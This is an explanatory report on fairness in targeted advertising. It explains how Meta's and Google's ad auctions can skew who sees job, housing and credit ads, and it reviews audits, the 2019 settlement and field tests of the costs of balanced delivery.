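# Fairness and Platform Revenue in Targeted Advertising

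## How an ad finds its audience, and what counts as unfair

Targeted advertising uses data about people to decide who sees an ad. It pays for many of the search engines, social networks and news sites that people use for free. Most targeted ads sell ordinary goods, such as running shoes, and missing one does little harm. Missing an ad for a job, housing, credit or education can do more harm. Singh (2020) points out in *Special Delivery* that people who never receive a job ad because of their gender or race lose the chance to apply. Ads of this sort, which people benefit from seeing, are called opportunity ads.

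Opportunity ads often reach men and women, or Black and white users, unequally, even when the advertiser has excluded nobody. This is skewed delivery, meaning that the people who see an ad differ demographically from the people who were eligible to see it. People have long disagreed about whether skew is unfair at all when groups differ in how much an ad interests them, and about how much reducing it would cost. Platforms earn their revenue by showing each ad to the people most likely to respond, so a rule that spreads ads more evenly might cost the platform or its advertisers money, or it might cost little.

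### Advertisers, platforms and users

An advertiser has a budget to buy space for its message on the screens of a platform's users. Users who see the ad may click on it, ignore it or hide it.

On much of the web, ad sales involve more parties than this. *Fairness in Online Ad Delivery* (Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2024) describes how, while a page loads, the website announces its ad space through one intermediary, an exchange holds an auction, and other intermediaries bid on behalf of advertisers. Google and Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram) now perform most of these roles themselves. They own the screen space, run the auction and place the advertisers' bids. Singh put the two companies' combined share of US digital advertising at about 60 percent in early 2020. The details below are mainly about Meta's system because Meta has published more than most companies about how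 its system works.

A platform has an interest in how people respond to ads as well as in how much advertisers offer for each slot. Baumann and colleagues note that people who see dull or upsetting ads may stop browsing, which leaves the platform with fewer slots to sell.

### Targeting and delivery

Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) divides the process into two stages: ad targeting, in which the advertiser chooses who may see an ad, and ad delivery, in which the platform chooses which of those people actually see it. For example, a hospital hiring nurses might target all adults within 25 miles of Cleveland. Several hundred thousand people might fit, but the hospital's budget might cover only twenty thousand of them. The platform chooses those twenty thousand during delivery.

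The eligible audience is everyone who fits the targeting criteria and has recently been active on the platform. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the working definition that Meta and the US government agreed on for housing ads, which counts users who received at least one ad of any kind in the previous thirty days. Activity matters because a platform can't show an ad to someone who never logs on. If more women than men use the app in a given week, more women will have a chance to see the ad, however the platform ranks it.

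Advertisers can now do little targeting of opportunity ads on Meta. As of May 2026, Meta's *Special Ad Categories* requires ads for housing, jobs and financial products in the US, Canada and Europe to be open to all genders and generally to everyone 18 or older. In the US and Canada, they must cover a radius of at least 15 miles around any chosen place. They also can't use lookalike audiences, which are lists of people who resemble an advertiser's existing customers. The rules have no separate category for education.

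Elsewhere on the platform, the two stages have become less distinct, and delivery increasingly determines who sees an ad. Meta's *Advantage+ audience* documents a setting that lets the delivery system look beyond the audience an advertiser described. Meta turns it on by default for new ads with broad targeting settings, though location, minimum age, language and explicit exclusions stay fixed. Meta's *Advantage Targeting* lists the expansion of interests and lookalikes as automatic for some goals, including clicks and app installs.

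### The auction

Each time a user scrolls toward an ad slot, Meta gathers the ads whose audience includes that user and holds an auction among them. The ad with the highest total value wins:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for the result it wants, say $2.00 for a click. The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how likely this user is to take that action. Machine learning models make the prediction from data such as the person's behavior on and off Facebook, the content of the ad and the time of day. Multiplying the bid by the estimated action rate gives the expected value of showing the ad once. A $2.00 bid for a click with a 2% chance of happening gives an expected value of four cents. Ad quality is a score for the ad itself, which falls if people keep hiding or reporting the ad or if its wording is sensational.

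In *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Meta engineers Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues write the same sum as an "advertiser bid" (what showing the ad once is worth to the advertiser) plus a "quality bid" (the ad's effect on the user's experience). Google's auction for ads on websites similarly ranks them by bid, campaign goals and quality score, according to its *About the Display Network ad auction*.

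An ad can therefore win against a higher bid if the platform expects the user to respond to the ad. Baumann and colleagues describe this as a subsidy for relevant ads. A less relevant ad is in effect penalized, and can lose even with a budget as large as the winner's.

### Automatic bidding

Advertisers rarely set a price for each user, because a campaign may enter far too many auctions to manage by hand. With automatic bidding, the advertiser sets goals for the campaign and the platform bids on its behalf (*Revenue Guarantees in Autobidding Platforms*, 2026). A common method is the pacing multiplier, a number between 0 and 1 that scales down all of the advertiser's values so that the budget lasts. With a multiplier of 0.5, the platform bids $1.00 for a click worth $2.00 to the advertiser. Deng and colleagues estimate that more than 80 percent of online advertising traffic now runs through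 automatic bidding (cited in *Optimal Type-Dependent Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Autobidding Agents with Budgets*, 2025).

The settings determine how much control the advertiser keeps. Under the basic option described in Meta's *Bid Strategy*, Meta looks for the cheapest results and raises the bid as needed, and the advertiser has no control over cost. With a bid cap, the advertiser sets a maximum bid. With a cost cap, the advertiser sets a target cost per result, which Meta tries to meet but doesn't guarantee.

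The advertiser also picks a goal, which affects who sees the ad. For example, according to Meta's *Bidding overview*, if the goal is app installs, Meta delivers the ad to people who are more likely to install the app. Similarly, an employer who chooses clicks as the goal for a job ad is asking to reach people who click, and may have no view on whether they are men or women.

The advertiser also can't easily find out what happened. Imana and colleagues point out that Meta doesn't report its individual bids, or the cost of each user, to the advertiser. Baumann and colleagues conclude that under automatic bidding, the platform is responsible for correcting skewed delivery, rather than each advertiser. That seems right as far as the mechanics go, since the advertiser doesn't set the bids or see them, and so can't adjust them.

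### Two routes to a skewed audience

In a hypothetical example, an employer runs a job ad open to everyone. The employer bids $2.00 per click, the platform predicts a 2% chance of a click for both men and women, and the ad's quality score is 0.01. The ad's total value is 2.00 × 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.05 for every user.

Suppose the best rival ad is worth 0.04 when the user is a man and 0.06 when the user is a woman, perhaps because a cosmetics company is bidding for women only. The job ad wins the men's slots and loses the women's, even though the employer bid the same for both groups and the platform predicted the same response from both. This is competitive spillover, in which other advertisers bid more for one group and so outbid an ad that treats all groups alike.

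To fix this, the employer would have to bid just over $2.50 for women, since 2.50 × 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.06. But Meta's rules for housing, job and finance ads forbid advertisers from choosing a gender or using bid multipliers, which let them bid more for some users than for others. The employer can only raise its bid for everybody or accept the skew, because the rules that stop advertisers from favoring one group also stop them from making up for a rival's favoritism.

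In a second version of the example, every rival ad is worth 0.045 for every user, and the platform predicts a 2% click rate for men and 1.5% for women. The job ad is still worth 0.05 for men, so it wins, but it is worth only 2.00 × 0.015 + 0.01 = 0.04 for women, so it loses. Every man sees the ad and no woman does, because of a difference of half a percentage point in predicted click rate. This is relevance optimization, which favors ads that the platform predicts a given user will respond to. Real audiences don't split so completely, because predictions and rival ads vary from person to person, but an auction with a single winner can still turn a small difference in predicted interest into a large difference in who sees the ad.

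It helps to put both cases in terms of a threshold. The job ad wins whenever the predicted click rate is above (the rival's value − 0.01) ÷ 2.00. With competitive spillover, the threshold is 1.5% for men and 2.5% for women, while the predicted rate is 2% for both. With relevance optimization, the threshold is 1.75% for everybody, and the predicted rates fall on either side of it. Baumann and colleagues use a simpler version without the quality score. In their model a platform that maximizes its own utility shows the ad when

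p > β / α

where p is the chance of a click, α is what the advertiser pays for one, and β is what the platform gains by showing the best alternative instead. Spillover is a group difference in β. Relevance optimization is a response to group differences in p.

Spillover and relevance optimization look identical to someone who only counts who saw the ad, but they call for different repairs. Neither better predictions nor deleting gender from the platform's models would reduce spillover, since the predictions in that example were already equal. Relevance optimization is harder to judge because the predictions may be right or wrong. If the models underestimate women's interest, correcting the error should help both women and the employer, but if women really do click less, there is no error to correct. Meta acknowledges that real differences in behavior may reflect past injustice, citing the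 US housing market and women who express less interest in physics careers because they have had fewer role models in the field.

The same arithmetic shows how fairness could conflict with revenue. Giving a woman's slot to the job ad lowers total value by 0.01 in the spillover example and by 0.005 in the other. Total value is a ranking score, not a payment, so these aren't cash losses, but read as dollars they would come to $100 and $50 for every ten thousand slots. The platform could absorb that loss, or it could raise the job ad's bids. Raising the bids would shift the cost to the employer and use up its budget sooner, so some users would no longer see the ad.

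### Measures of fairness

Whether an audience is skewed can depend on whether we count impressions or reach. An impression is one showing of an ad. Reach is the number of different people who see the ad at least once. The table shows an invented ad with ten eligible men and ten eligible women. Its click rates are unrealistically high to keep the numbers small (real ones are usually under 10%, according to Baumann and colleagues), and everyone who would click does so once they have seen the ad.

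| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible users | 10 | 10 |
| Would click if they saw the ad | 4 | 2 |
| Impressions | 6 | 6 |
| Reach | 4 | 2 |
| People who clicked | 2 | 1 |

This ad had six impressions among women and six among men, but it reached twice as many men: two women saw it three times each, while the men's six impressions were spread across four people. Reach seems the better measure of access for a job ad, since a person learns little from seeing the same ad a third time. The criteria below are therefore based on reach.

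Statistical parity requires each group to see the ad at the same rate, or P(sees ad | man) = P(sees ad | woman). Here 4 in 10 men and 2 in 10 women see it, so the ad fails this test.

Equality of opportunity requires that, among people who would click on the ad, each group sees it at the same rate: P(sees ad | man who would click) = P(sees ad | woman who would click). Two of the four interested men and one of the two interested women saw it. Both rates are 50%, so the ad passes.

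Predictive parity requires that men and women who saw the ad click on it at the same rate: P(clicks | man who saw ad) = P(clicks | woman who saw ad). Both rates are again 50%, so the ad passes.

So the same delivery is fair by two standards and unfair by the third. Suppose the platform tries to repair that by showing the ad to two more women, which brings women's reach up to four. Eight women haven't seen it yet, and only one of them would click. If the platform leaves her out, statistical parity now holds, but only one of the four women who saw the ad clicks, against two of four men, and predictive parity is gone. If the platform includes her, the click rates match, but now every interested woman has seen the ad and only half of the interested men have, so equality of opportunity is gone. (The platform could also get to statistical parity by dropping two of the men. That is leveling down: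 the numbers match, and no woman has gained anything.)

No cleverer choice of users would get around this. In any group,

share who see the ad × click rate among them = share who would click × share of those who see the ad

because both sides count the same people, those who see the ad and click on it. If statistical parity and predictive parity both hold, the left side is the same for men and women. If equality of opportunity holds too, the right side can be the same only if equal shares of men and women would click in the first place. When those shares differ, any two of the criteria can hold together but all three can't, except in the useless case where nobody who would click ever sees the ad. If the shares are equal, the conflict disappears. An ad that suffers only from competitive spillover can in principle satisfy all three at once.

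Choosing among these criteria requires deciding what a click is evidence of. Predictive parity makes most sense if clicks reflect what people really want, and Baumann and colleagues say its proponents may defend it on those grounds. Statistical parity makes most sense if seeing the ad is itself the benefit, or if one distrusts clicks because past exclusion has shaped them. Meta objects that spreading an ad evenly may displace another ad, possibly for another job, that would have been more useful to the viewer. This objection is reasonable when job ads compete with each other, but weaker when a job ad is losing to an ad for cosmetics.

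Equality of opportunity is an attractive middle position, but it is hard to check. Fourteen of the twenty people in the table never saw the ad, and no platform has a record of what they would have done. A platform can only predict this, and its predictions may contribute to the unfairness. Checking the other two criteria requires only delivery and click records, plus some knowledge of each user's group.

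Timmaraju and colleagues observe that the name for matching an ad's audience to its eligible audience depends on how one interprets the advertiser's targeting. It is equality of opportunity if the targeting is a test of who qualifies for the ad, and statistical parity if the targeting is a rough guess at who might be interested. The second interpretation is more natural for opportunity ads because their targeting is now so broad. Being an adult who lives near Cleveland, for example, does little to qualify someone for a nursing job.

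### What the law protects

Housing, jobs and credit have special legal protection because so much else in a person's life depends on them, and because landlords, employers and lenders have a long history of refusing people because of their race or sex. The US Congress banned discrimination in employment with the Civil Rights Act of 1964, in housing with the Fair Housing Act of 1968 and in credit with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. Platforms have written such laws into their terms. For example, Meta's *Discriminatory Practices* policy bans advertisers from using its audience tools to wrongfully exclude groups, and requires them to obey discrimination laws on housing, employment and financial products.

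Intentional discrimination means treating people differently because of a protected trait, as when an employer targets a job ad to men only. Indirect discrimination, which US lawyers call disparate impact, occurs when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended to exclude that group.

In both invented auctions, the employer opened its ad to everyone and the platform applied one formula to all users. Unless there was a hidden motive, a complaint would have to allege indirect discrimination, and the practice at issue would be the platform's auction. The dispute would then be largely about justification, meaning whether picking the ad with the highest total value serves a good enough purpose and whether a less skewed rule would serve it nearly as well. The cost of fair delivery therefore matters legally as well as commercially,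 because it is hard to justify refusing a fairer rule that costs the platform almost nothing.

The two legal ideas can also conflict. To reach statistical parity in the relevance example, the platform would have to accept a 1.5% click rate from women while requiring 1.75% from men. Meta's paper describes such group-specific thresholds as unequal treatment for the sake of similar outcomes. Under a 2022 US settlement, Meta built the Variance Reduction System to bring a housing ad's actual audience closer to its eligible audience. The system adjusts bids without access to any individual's gender or race. Baumann and colleagues reply that such a system, if it works, has the same effect as using those traits directly.

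## Tests of the tools that advertisers use to choose an audience

Meta began limiting the targeting of opportunity ads fairly recently. In 2016, the company, then called Facebook, let advertisers exclude people from the audience for a housing ad using a label that closely tracked race. Journalists and researchers discovered this by using the targeting tools, as any advertiser could.

### Excluding users by "ethnic affinity"

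In October 2016, reporters at ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, bought a Facebook ad aimed at people who were house hunting. They excluded anyone with an "affinity" for African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic people. Facebook approved the ad 15 minutes after they placed the order, according to ProPublica's *Facebook Lets Advertisers Exclude Users by Race*. The reporters had placed the ad in Facebook's housing categories, but it didn't advertise housing, so Facebook might still have rejected a similar ad from a landlord.

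Facebook replied that ethnic affinity wasn't the same as race, which it didn't ask users about. It assigned affinity labels based on the pages and posts they liked. It also defended exclusion as a common way to test marketing. For example, an advertiser might run a campaign in English that excludes the Hispanic affinity group, then compare it with the same campaign in Spanish. That is a reasonable use for most products, but it doesn't explain why landlords needed the option.

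The next month, Facebook said it would stop letting advertisers filter by ethnicity when placing housing, employment and credit ads, as *Facebook tweaks race-based ad targeting policy* (2016) reported. In February 2017 the company announced an automated system to enforce the ban. Housing, employment and credit advertisers who chose their audiences in other ways would have to certify that they were obeying anti-discrimination law.

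ProPublica tested Facebook again in November 2017 with dozens of ads for rental housing that didn't exist. The reporters repeated the exclusions from 2016 and added others, including Jews, Spanish speakers, mothers of high school kids and people interested in wheelchair ramps. Facebook approved every ad within three minutes, except one that excluded people interested in Islam, which took 22 minutes. The reporters never saw a certification screen. Facebook also approved an ad that targeted only Brooklyn ZIP codes where more than half of the residents were non-Hispanic white. The only change the reporters could find in the ad-buying system was that "ethnic affinity" was now called "multicultural affinity" and had moved from the "Demographics" menu to "Behaviors".

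Facebook blamed a technical failure and said its system had flagged millions of other ads. ProPublica's retest is better evidence than the original test because these ads were plainly for housing. But it only tested whether Facebook would approve such ads. ProPublica deleted each ad as soon as Facebook approved it, so the test didn't show who would have seen them.

### Other routes to the same audience

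Even perfect enforcement of the ban would have left other ways to exclude people. Speicher, Ali and colleagues (2018), in *Potential for Discrimination in Online Targeted Advertising*, examined three: choosing users by their attributes, uploading a list of named people, and asking Facebook for a lookalike audience. They argued that what makes targeting discriminatory is who ends up in the audience, whichever settings the advertiser used to get there. Their main measure was the representation ratio:

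representation ratio = share of relevant group members targeted ÷ share of other relevant users targeted

Relevant users are those who would find the ad useful. If an advertiser targets 30% of relevant women and 20% of relevant men, the ratio for women is 1.5. Speicher and colleagues suggested treating a ratio above 1.25 or below 0.8 as discriminatory, based on the "80% rule" that US lawyers use as a rough test for disparate impact in hiring. They couldn't observe which users were relevant, so they assumed that these users had the same demographic mix as the whole population. In practice, the ratio therefore tests for statistical parity at the targeting stage.

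Facebook tracked more than 1,100 standard attributes for each US user. To see which ones could stand in for race, the researchers uploaded lists of North Carolina voters, whose public records include race, and checked how many people on each list had each attribute. The table gives some of the ratios for Black users.

| Attribute | Representation ratio for Black users |
|---|---|
| African American affinity | 7.06 |
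| Very liberal politics | 6.44 |
| Interest in online games | 4.91 |
| Interest in mountain biking | 0.35 |
| Conservative politics | 0.22 |
| Very conservative politics | 0.18 |

Banning the first attribute would have achieved little, since an advertiser could get almost the same skew from the second. For Asian users, liberal politics and frequent travel were the strongest signals among the standard attributes.

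Advertisers could also search hundreds of thousands of narrower interests. Women made up 90% of the users interested in the magazine *Marie Claire*, compared with 54% of US Facebook users, so women were about 7.7 times as likely as men to be in that audience. Facebook's suggestions helped advertisers find interests with skewed audiences. Starting from "Fox", whose audience was 37% conservative, the researchers followed suggested interests for six steps and reached "The Sean Hannity Show", whose audience was 95% conservative.

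An advertiser can target people without selecting any attributes by uploading a list of names, phone numbers or email addresses, which Facebook matches to accounts. Speicher and colleagues uploaded random samples of 10,000 North Carolina voters who shared a trait, and found that advertisers could reach between 57% and 71% of each sample. Facebook labeled 91% of the matched users from the list of women as women, and 83% of those from the list of Black voters as having African American affinity. The figure for Asian voters was only 29%, probably more because of Facebook's labels than the list, since the voter file recorded everyone on it as Asian. A platform would struggle to detect this method, because the advertiser never uploads the trait it used to pick the names.

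Advertisers could then use lookalike audiences to scale up a skewed list. From each list of 10,000 people, Facebook built five audiences of about 4.2 million users each, 21 million in total, ranked by how closely they resembled the people on the list. African American affinity was 5.5 times as common on the list of Black voters as in the US population, and still 5.2 times as common in the closest lookalike audience. Among all the lookalikes built from lists of a single ethnic group, only the closest match to the list of white voters fell within the 1.25 threshold.

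The researchers didn't advertise to any of these people. Like ProPublica, they tested what a determined advertiser could do, and neither study measured how many advertisers did it. Some certainly used the more obvious options. ProPublica found job ads from Uber and Verizon Wireless that excluded users by age and gender, but these few examples don't show how common the practice was.

### The 2019 settlement

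Lawsuits followed ProPublica's first report. In March 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance, a US civil rights group, sued Facebook for letting landlords and real estate brokers keep women, families with children and others from seeing their ads, as ProPublica (2018) reported. A year later Facebook settled that case and four others. The other plaintiffs included the Communications Workers of America (a labor union) and job seekers whose lawyers included the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Facebook paid just under $5 million, according to Marketing Dive. It also gave the fair housing groups a $500,000 advertising credit, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (2019).

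The changes to the ad system mattered more. The ACLU's *Summary of Settlements Between Civil Rights Advocates and Facebook* (2019), a joint statement by the two sides, describes a separate portal for housing, employment and credit ads. The ACLU's *Exhibit A Programmatic Relief* contains the detailed terms. In the new portal, advertisers could no longer:

- target by age, gender, multicultural affinity or ZIP code
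- draw an area with a radius of less than 15 miles
- exclude people by interests, behaviors or demographics
- use any targeting option whose name described a protected group or seemed related to one

Facebook also agreed to build a page where anyone could search all current housing ads, including ads aimed at other people. It promised only to study its delivery algorithms for possible bias, with help from outside experts.

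The last item on the list depends on a targeting option's name, the approach that Speicher and colleagues had criticized a year earlier. The name "online games" doesn't suggest race. The terms also don't mention uploaded customer lists, which advertisers could keep using.

Venkatadri and Mislove (2020), in *On the Potential for Discrimination via Composition*, tested the new portal. Its options were much less skewed than the old portal's. *Marie Claire* was gone, and most of the 393 remaining attributes were only mildly skewed. But advertisers could still combine them. An interest in electrical engineering had a representation ratio of 3.71 for men, and an interest in cars had a ratio of 2.18. Requiring both raised the ratio to 12.43. If the two interests had been unrelated among men and among women, the ratios would have multiplied to about 8.1, so the overlap between the interests made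 the skew worse.

Even after the researchers removed the tenth of attributes most skewed toward men, they could still find a pair of the remaining attributes with a ratio of 5.23. Combinations reach fewer people than single attributes, but the typical pair among those most skewed toward women still covered about 570,000 women, far more than most advertisers can afford to reach. The researchers found the same pattern on Facebook's ordinary interface and on Google and LinkedIn. Pairs chosen at random also tended to be somewhat more skewed than single attributes, so an employer could narrow its audience for innocent reasons and end up excluding mostly women.

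### Special Ad Audiences

The settlement allowed Facebook to keep lookalike audiences for housing, job and credit ads if the algorithm stopped using age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, ZIP code and whom a user was interested in. The algorithm could still use country, region, profession, field of study and most online behavior. Facebook called the new version Special Ad Audiences.

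Lookalike audiences and Special Ad Audiences were both available for a time, so Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) could compare them directly in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*. In late 2019 they built lists of 10,000 New York voters with a known mix of men and women. From each list they created one audience of each type, with about 2.3 million users each, and showed both audiences the same bland ad for Google's search engine.

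When the list contained only women, 96.1% of the people who saw the ad through the lookalike audience were women, compared with 91.2% through the Special Ad Audience. This reduced the ratio from about 25 women per man to about 10, which is still far from even. When the list contained only men, over 99% of the people reached through the lookalike audience were men, compared with over 95% through the Special Ad Audience. The results for age were similar. The largest change was for a list of people aged 65 and over, for which the Special Ad Audience lowered the average age of the people reached by up to six years.

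These figures come from ads that ran, so they include any skew that Facebook's delivery system added. For example, even when a lookalike audience was built from a list that was half men, about 70% of the people who saw the ad were men. But delivery should affect both tools about equally, so it can't explain why they gave such similar results.

Facebook doesn't report who sees an ad by race, so the researchers measured the racial makeup of audiences without running ads. They built each audience from a list of 10,000 North Carolina voters, either all Black or all white. They then used Facebook's size estimates to work out how many people in each audience were on two much larger lists, one of Black voters and one of white voters.

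| Source list | Tool | Share of Black voters included | Share of white voters included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters | Special Ad Audience | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters | Special Ad Audience | 10.4% | 35.8% |

The new tool did not reduce racial skew. In repeated trials, audiences built from white voters were about as skewed as with the old tool, and those built from Black voters were slightly more skewed. The evidence is weaker than for gender, because most people in these audiences weren't on either of the larger lists and Sapiezynski and colleagues couldn't determine their race.

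This doesn't mean that Facebook broke the agreement, and the researchers said they didn't believe it had. The algorithm was designed to find people who resembled those on the list. If everyone on the list is a woman, they will tend to favor pages, apps and ads that are more popular with women than with men. An algorithm that looks for similar behavior will therefore find mostly women, even if it has no data on anyone's gender.

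The researchers also tested the tool as an employer might use it, to find people similar to current staff. They chose Facebook as the employer and generated 12 million possible email addresses ending in @fb.com, of which about 11,000 matched real accounts. They then ran a generic job ad to a Special Ad Audience built from those accounts and to another built from random US phone numbers. Men made up 88% of the people who saw the ad in the first audience and 54% in the second. Facebook reported that its workforce was 63% men, so the first group was more male than the staff it was meant to resemble. This was a single trial with an unusual employer, and other companies might get less skewed results.

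Sapiezynski and colleagues suggested removing both tools for housing, job and credit ads until someone found a better fix. Meta agreed to retire Special Ad Audiences for housing ads as part of its 2022 settlement with the US government, and chose to do the same for job and credit ads (Meta, 2022). From August 2022, advertisers could no longer create these audiences in Meta's main ad tool, and in October Meta began pausing the remaining ads that used them.

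### Where the restrictions apply now

The 2019 settlement had a three-year term, but Meta has kept its restrictions and extended them to more countries. Meta gives these dates and distances:

| Where the ad runs | Restrictions required since | Smallest radius allowed |
|---|---|---|
| United States | December 2019 | 15 miles |
| Canada | December 2020 | 15 miles |
| Europe | December 2021 | 15 km (about 9 miles) |
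| Elsewhere | Optional, unless the advertiser is based in the US | None if the advertiser opts out |

Meta's advertising policy refers to "certain parts of Europe" without listing the countries. Credit advertisers there can choose an age range to meet local requirements. EU law separately bans targeting based on sensitive data such as ethnicity or religion. In the US, Meta widened the credit category in January 2025 to cover financial products and services in general.

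The 2019 terms did not restrict uploaded lists, but Meta began making certain customer lists ineligible in March 2025. Outside the US, Canada and Europe, a local employer advertising to local people can opt out of all the restrictions. Meta's general ban on wrongful exclusion still applies to that employer, much as it applied to landlords on Facebook in 2016.

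## Field tests of what it costs to reach different groups

Limits on targeting can't help an advertiser that already wants to reach everyone. In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2018) worked with such an advertiser, a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and math (STEM). In a 2016 test, the website ran the same Facebook ad in 191 countries. The ad had a picture and the words "Information about STEM careers", and could be shown to all men and women over 18. The website bid up to 20 cents a click for everyone. In 29 countries, most of them wealthy, that bid reached too few people, so the website raised it to as much as 60 cents.

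### A career ad that reached more men

Men received 2.53 million impressions and women 1.98 million, a gap of 28%. The gap in reach was wider, about 44% by the paper's regression estimates, because women who saw the ad tended to see it more often than men did.

Women who saw the ad clicked on it more often than men did (0.167% of the time, compared with 0.131%), so a lack of interest among women does not appear to explain the result. Lambrecht and Tucker also asked 152 Americans how likely they would be to click, and men and women gave almost the same answers.

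Women were not hard to find on Facebook either. They made up 54% of its US users and liked and commented on more posts than men did. Facebook's planning tool counted 33 million women in the US with an interest in science or engineering, compared with 26 million men.

Alternatively, the algorithm may have learned local prejudices about women's work. If so, the gap should have been wider in countries where women had fewer opportunities. Lambrecht and Tucker compared countries by women's participation in the workforce, girls' primary and secondary schooling, a World Bank index of gender equality, and national income. None of these significantly predicted the gap in reach.

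The comparison between countries is weaker evidence than the click rates. The equality index covered only 42 countries, and the researchers grouped countries that had no data with the low scorers. When they looked at impressions instead of reach, two of the measures did matter. The gap was wider where more women worked and narrower where more girls attended secondary school. Comparing countries also can't detect a prejudice that is equally strong everywhere.

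### The price of reaching women

Lambrecht and Tucker concluded that the likely cause was competitive spillover, with other advertisers outbidding the website for women. The prices the website paid are consistent with this, even though a click cost about 12 cents for either sex, with a difference of less than a hundredth of a cent. Women clicked more often, so each impression cost about a quarter more for women than for men. The website had also set the same maximum bid for everyone, so it may have lost the auctions for the women who were most expensive to reach, and their prices would then be missing from these figures.

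For more direct evidence, the researchers collected the bids that Facebook recommended to advertisers for each age group and sex. The recommended bids averaged 45 cents and were about 5 cents higher for women than for men. The table compares the recommendations with the results of the career ad.

| Age | Extra impressions for men | Click rate, men | Click rate, women | Extra suggested bid for women |
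|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 15% | 0.15% | 0.18% | 2 cents |
| 25–34 | 34% | 0.13% | 0.15% | 13 cents |
| 35–44 | 45% | 0.12% | 0.17% | 10 cents |
| 45–54 | 37% | 0.13% | 0.18% | 3 cents |
| 55 and over | 22% | 0.16% | 0.21% | 8 cents |

The premium was largest for women between 25 and 44, and men of that age received far more impressions than women did. But the match between premium and impressions is loose, because the gap in impressions was also large at ages 45 to 54, where the premium was only about 3 cents. The estimates are imprecise, and Facebook didn't publish the formula behind its recommendations.

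Other advertisers have a plausible reason to pay more to reach women. Lambrecht and Tucker cite an estimate that women control $4.3 trillion of the $5.9 trillion that US consumers spend. They also analyzed campaigns by a retailer of household goods and found that, among people who clicked on its ads, women were more likely than men to put something in their shopping carts.

### What the design can't exclude

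The researchers called their work a field test rather than an experiment because they didn't randomize who saw the ad. Facebook chose the viewers, so the click rates describe only those people. Women as a whole could have been less interested than men, with Facebook showing the ad to the few who were most interested. But spillover should also produce higher click rates among the women who see an ad, because the ad can beat competing ads only for women who are especially likely to click.

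Lambrecht and Tucker also considered whether Facebook was trying to collect equal numbers of clicks from different groups. They rejected this because clicks varied widely by age. But the numbers for men and women were close, at 3,570 and 3,507 clicks. The age comparison doesn't rule out that Facebook was balancing clicks by sex alone, though there is no evidence that it was.

The researchers called their evidence for spillover suggestive rather than conclusive. They never saw rival bids or Facebook's predictions, so they couldn't tell whether the algorithm was biased as well. They also tested only one ad, so they couldn't see whether a different job would have attracted a different audience.

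They repeated the test in the US on three other platforms, spending less than $200 on each.

| Platform | Impressions, women | Impressions, men | Click rate, women | Click rate, men | Cost per click, women | Cost per click, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's ads on websites | 26,817 | 38,000 | 1.71% | 0.97% | $0.20 | $0.19 |
| Instagram | 1,560 | 9,595 | 0.27% | 0.59% | $1.74 | $0.95 |
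| Twitter | 52,363 | 66,243 | Not available | Not available | Not available | Not available |

Men saw the ad more than women in every test, but the cause may have differed. The Google results resemble Facebook's. On Instagram, women clicked less than men, so relevance optimization could explain some of the skew, and the high price for women is based on only about four clicks. On Twitter, a thousand impressions cost about 59 cents for women and 71 cents for men, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that women saw the ad less because they cost more to reach. However, Twitter charged for engagement rather than impressions, so the lower price for women may reflect lower engagement.

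### Skew without a difference in price

In a later study, *Apparent Algorithmic Discrimination and Real-Time Algorithmic Learning in Digital Search Advertising*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2024) found a cause of unequal delivery that doesn't depend on price. They started from an earlier finding that Google searches for typically Black names brought up more ads for criminal background checks. They set up 865 Google campaigns, each showing an ad about federal jobs to people who searched for a particular full name. About half of the first names were typical of Black Americans and half of white Americans.

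After six weeks, Google still considered the ad eligible to appear for 22% of the Black names but only 11% of the white names, although click rates were almost identical, at 0.53% and 0.56%. The gap arose because Google needed a certain number of impressions before it could give the ad a quality score, and the scores it gave were always low. People searched for the white names more often, so Google had scored 95% of those campaigns, compared with 74% for the Black names. Among names with similar search volumes, race made no difference.

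In the researchers' example, an algorithm needs 100 viewers from each group to identify a bad ad. That is about 3% of a group of 3,000 but a third of a group of 300. Members of the smaller group would be more likely to see the bad ad even if prices and interest were equal across groups, because fewer people share the testing.

### Trying to buy balance

When ads cost more to show to women, an advertiser could run separate campaigns for men and women and spend more on the one for women. Lambrecht and Tucker tried to target their career ad by sex in this way, but Facebook automatically rejected it because its policy didn't allow employment ads to exclude either sex. The researchers noted that US law was unsettled on whether an employer could use targeting to show a job to more members of a protected group. Meta still forbids targeting job ads by sex.

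Ads for public services face fewer restrictions. In *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) tested the two-campaign approach with a US state agency that was using Google search ads to promote a website with advice and grants for people starting businesses. In 2024, a campaign designed to get the most clicks gave men 55.0% of impressions among users whose sex Google had inferred. The researchers then split the budget equally between men and women for six weeks in early 2025. Men's share fell only to 52.2%, because impressions for women cost more. To get closer to half, the agency would have had to spend more on women than on men.

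The narrower targeting also raised the overall cost per impression, and it left out everyone whose sex Google didn't know. When Corpus and Koenecke added those users back, the ads were cheaper, but men's share was 54.7%, too close to the original figure to count as a clear improvement. The old and new campaigns also ran at different times of year, so some of the changes may have had other causes.

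Nonprofits may also be unable to reach more expensive groups because Google's advertising grants cap their bids at $2.00 per click, as Corpus and Koenecke point out. Gelauff, Goel and colleagues (2020) report in *Advertising for Demographically Fair Outcomes* that when they recruited people for civic projects, the traits Facebook inferred about its users were too inaccurate to produce a balanced group. Uploaded lists of registered voters worked much better.

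### Spanish speakers and food assistance

The clearest figures on what balance costs an advertiser come from GetCalFresh, a service that helps Californians apply for food assistance (formerly food stamps). Code for America, the nonprofit that runs it, wanted its ads to reach a fair share of Spanish speakers. In San Diego County, about 23% of adults below the poverty line mainly speak Spanish at home, but under Google's default settings only about 7% of the applicants the ads brought in were Spanish speakers.

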